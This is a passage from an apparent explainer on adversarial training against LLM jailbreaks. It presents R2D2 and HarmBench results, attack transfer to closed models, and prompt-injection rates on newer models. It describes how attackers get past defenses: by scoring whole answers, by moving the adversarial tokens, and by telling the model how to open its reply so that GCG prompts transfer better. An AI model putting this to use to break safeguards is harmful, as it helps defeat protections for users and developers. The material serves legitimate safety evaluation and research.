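The away loss makes the target string less likely, whereas GCG searches for a prompt that makes it more likely. The toward loss makes a fixed refusal more likely. The third loss is the usual one for fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, and it keeps the model useful.

Suppose that, under attack, the bakery's model gives the target string a probability of 0.8 and the refusal 0.05. The away loss is 1.6 and the toward loss is 3.0. If training lowers the target string's probability to 0.01 and raises the refusal's to 0.9, the losses fall to 0.01 and 0.11. Without the toward loss, the model could lower the away loss by answering with gibberish, or by complying but opening its answer with different words.

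R2D2's full training run made 4,000 prompt improvements over 500 steps. Generating 4,000 GCG prompts from scratch at 20 minutes each would take about 1,300 hours on an A100. The full run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

Mazeika and colleagues compare R2D2 with Zephyr because they trained R2D2 from the same base model, using Zephyr's code. The table shows success rates in percent.

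| Attack | Zephyr, standard | R2D2, standard | Zephyr, contextual | R2D2, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 83.0 | 1.0 | 86.0 | 48.0 |
| GCG | 90.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 21.0 |
| PEZ | 79.6 | 0.1 | 81.6 | 11.2 |
| GBDA | 80.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.8 |
| AutoDAN | 97.5 | 10.5 | 96.0 | 43.0 |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 77.0 | 47.0 | 80.0 | 69.0 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| TAP | 83.0 | 76.5 | 91.0 | 78.0 |

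On the standard behaviors, R2D2 stopped GCG, PEZ and GBDA almost completely. It was much less effective against attacks that write readable prompts, such as TAP, whose success rate fell only from 83.0% to 76.5%. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

In the contextual results, R2D2 complied with 48.0% of direct requests but only 0.8% of the same requests with a GBDA suffix added. R2D2 therefore seems to have learned partly to refuse prompts that contain gibberish. If so, it might also refuse a harmless question followed by gibberish, though that would matter little in practice. The more serious problem is that an attacker can do better by leaving the suffix out.

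R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5. The two models had different fine-tuning data, so the adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

### Changing the attack after the defense

A model that resists GCG may still fail against a different attack. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on GCG attacks, then tested them against other attacks. Five rounds of training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. The protection carried over to BEAST, an attack that builds a suffix one token at a time without gradients. In larger models, it also carried over fairly well to attacks that inserted the adversarial tokens shortly before the end of the prompt. But when the tokens came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

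An attacker can also change the objective. Geisler and colleagues got past circuit breakers on Llama 3 by scoring whole answers instead of using a fixed target string. R2D2 should be tested in a similar way, because its away loss suppresses the same kind of target string that GCG uses. Its 0.0% attack success rate therefore shows that it resists the attack it was trained against, but does not rule out other suffixes that could break it.

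More computation helps both attackers and defenders. Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as a defender uses more for adversarial training. On a log-log plot of attacker against defender computation, every line had a slope below 1. If the slope is 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much computation forces the attacker to use only twice as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size they tested, but it shrank as the models grew. They suggest that very large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, but the trend would have to continue well beyond the classifiers they tested.

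### Transfer to closed models

PEZ and GBDA need access to a model's weights, so an attacker can use them against a closed model only through transfer. Mazeika and colleagues tested transfer with GCG but not with PEZ or GBDA. The table shows some of their results on the standard behaviors, in percent. Unlike GCG, TAP attacked each target directly.

| Target | Direct request | GCG transfer | TAP | Human templates |
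|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 16.5 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 35.0 | 55.8 | 46.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 43.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 41.7 | 1.5 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 15.6 | 39.0 | 11.1 |

Results on a closed model should include the model's version date, because its behavior can change between versions. The November version of GPT-3.5 complied with twice as many direct requests as the June version, but it resisted the human templates far better, probably because OpenAI had added a safeguard against known templates. Testing only the templates would have made GPT-3.5 look safer overall.

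The Claude and Gemini services include filters that testers can't turn off, so their low scores reflect the whole service and not the model alone. A blocked prompt might well work without the filter. This doesn't matter to customers, who face the same filter, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those of open models. To the best of Mazeika and colleagues' knowledge, the OpenAI models had no such filter.

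In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make GCG prompts transfer better in two ways. They told the model in the prompt how to begin its answer, so that the search would not have to force an opening the model would not otherwise use. They also computed the loss on only the first few tokens of that opening, to avoid penalizing small differences in wording or formatting.

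They optimized prompts on Llama 3 8B with 20 harmful requests and tested the prompts on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors, using HarmBench's classifier as the judge. Their results can therefore be compared with HarmBench's results for direct requests on three of the same models, although small differences may come from the setup, such as the system prompt.

| Target | Direct request, from HarmBench | Ordinary GCG, transferred | Guided version, transferred |
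|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 2.2 | 21.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 17.8 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 13.5 |

Ordinary GCG gained almost nothing over direct requests on these models. It succeeded 46.8% of the time on a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, compared with 31.5% on Llama 3, the model used to build the prompts. A prompt can evidently work better on a weak target than on the model it was built on, so a high transfer rate may be due more to the target than to the prompt.

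The guided version did much better than ordinary GCG, mostly because of the instruction. Averaged over seven target models, success was 18.4% with ordinary GCG, 14.1% with the shorter loss, 44.8% with the instruction added and 50.3% with both changes. All four versions included optimized tokens, so these averages don't show how well the instruction would have worked without them.

A PEZ suffix that fails on Llama 2, where the attacker has full access to the weights, has little chance of working on a closed model that refuses just as firmly. PEZ prompts for classifying film reviews did work on other language models, but those prompts helped the models do what the user asked, which is very different from overcoming a refusal.

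### Newer models

A brief literature search found no published results for PEZ or GBDA as jailbreaks on chat models released since the start of 2025. Some results may exist, since *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) lists GBDA among its baselines. The HarmBench pattern suggests both would score close to zero on a model that refuses nearly every direct request. They might do better on a newer open model with weak safety training, but so would direct requests.

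Success rates for other attacks still vary widely between targets. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested prompt injection with instructions hidden in documents. The average success rate was 89.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, 83.8% on Mistral 7B, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. The models differed in age and developer as well as size, so the results don't show why Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate.

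Success against Claude Sonnet 5 also depended on the type of attack. On four types of injection, including instructions to override the task and attempts to extract data, the success rate was between 0% and 5%, so a red-teamer who tried only those four would have thought the model almost immune. For the average success rate to reach 10.7%, the model must have been considerably more vulnerable to at least one other type.
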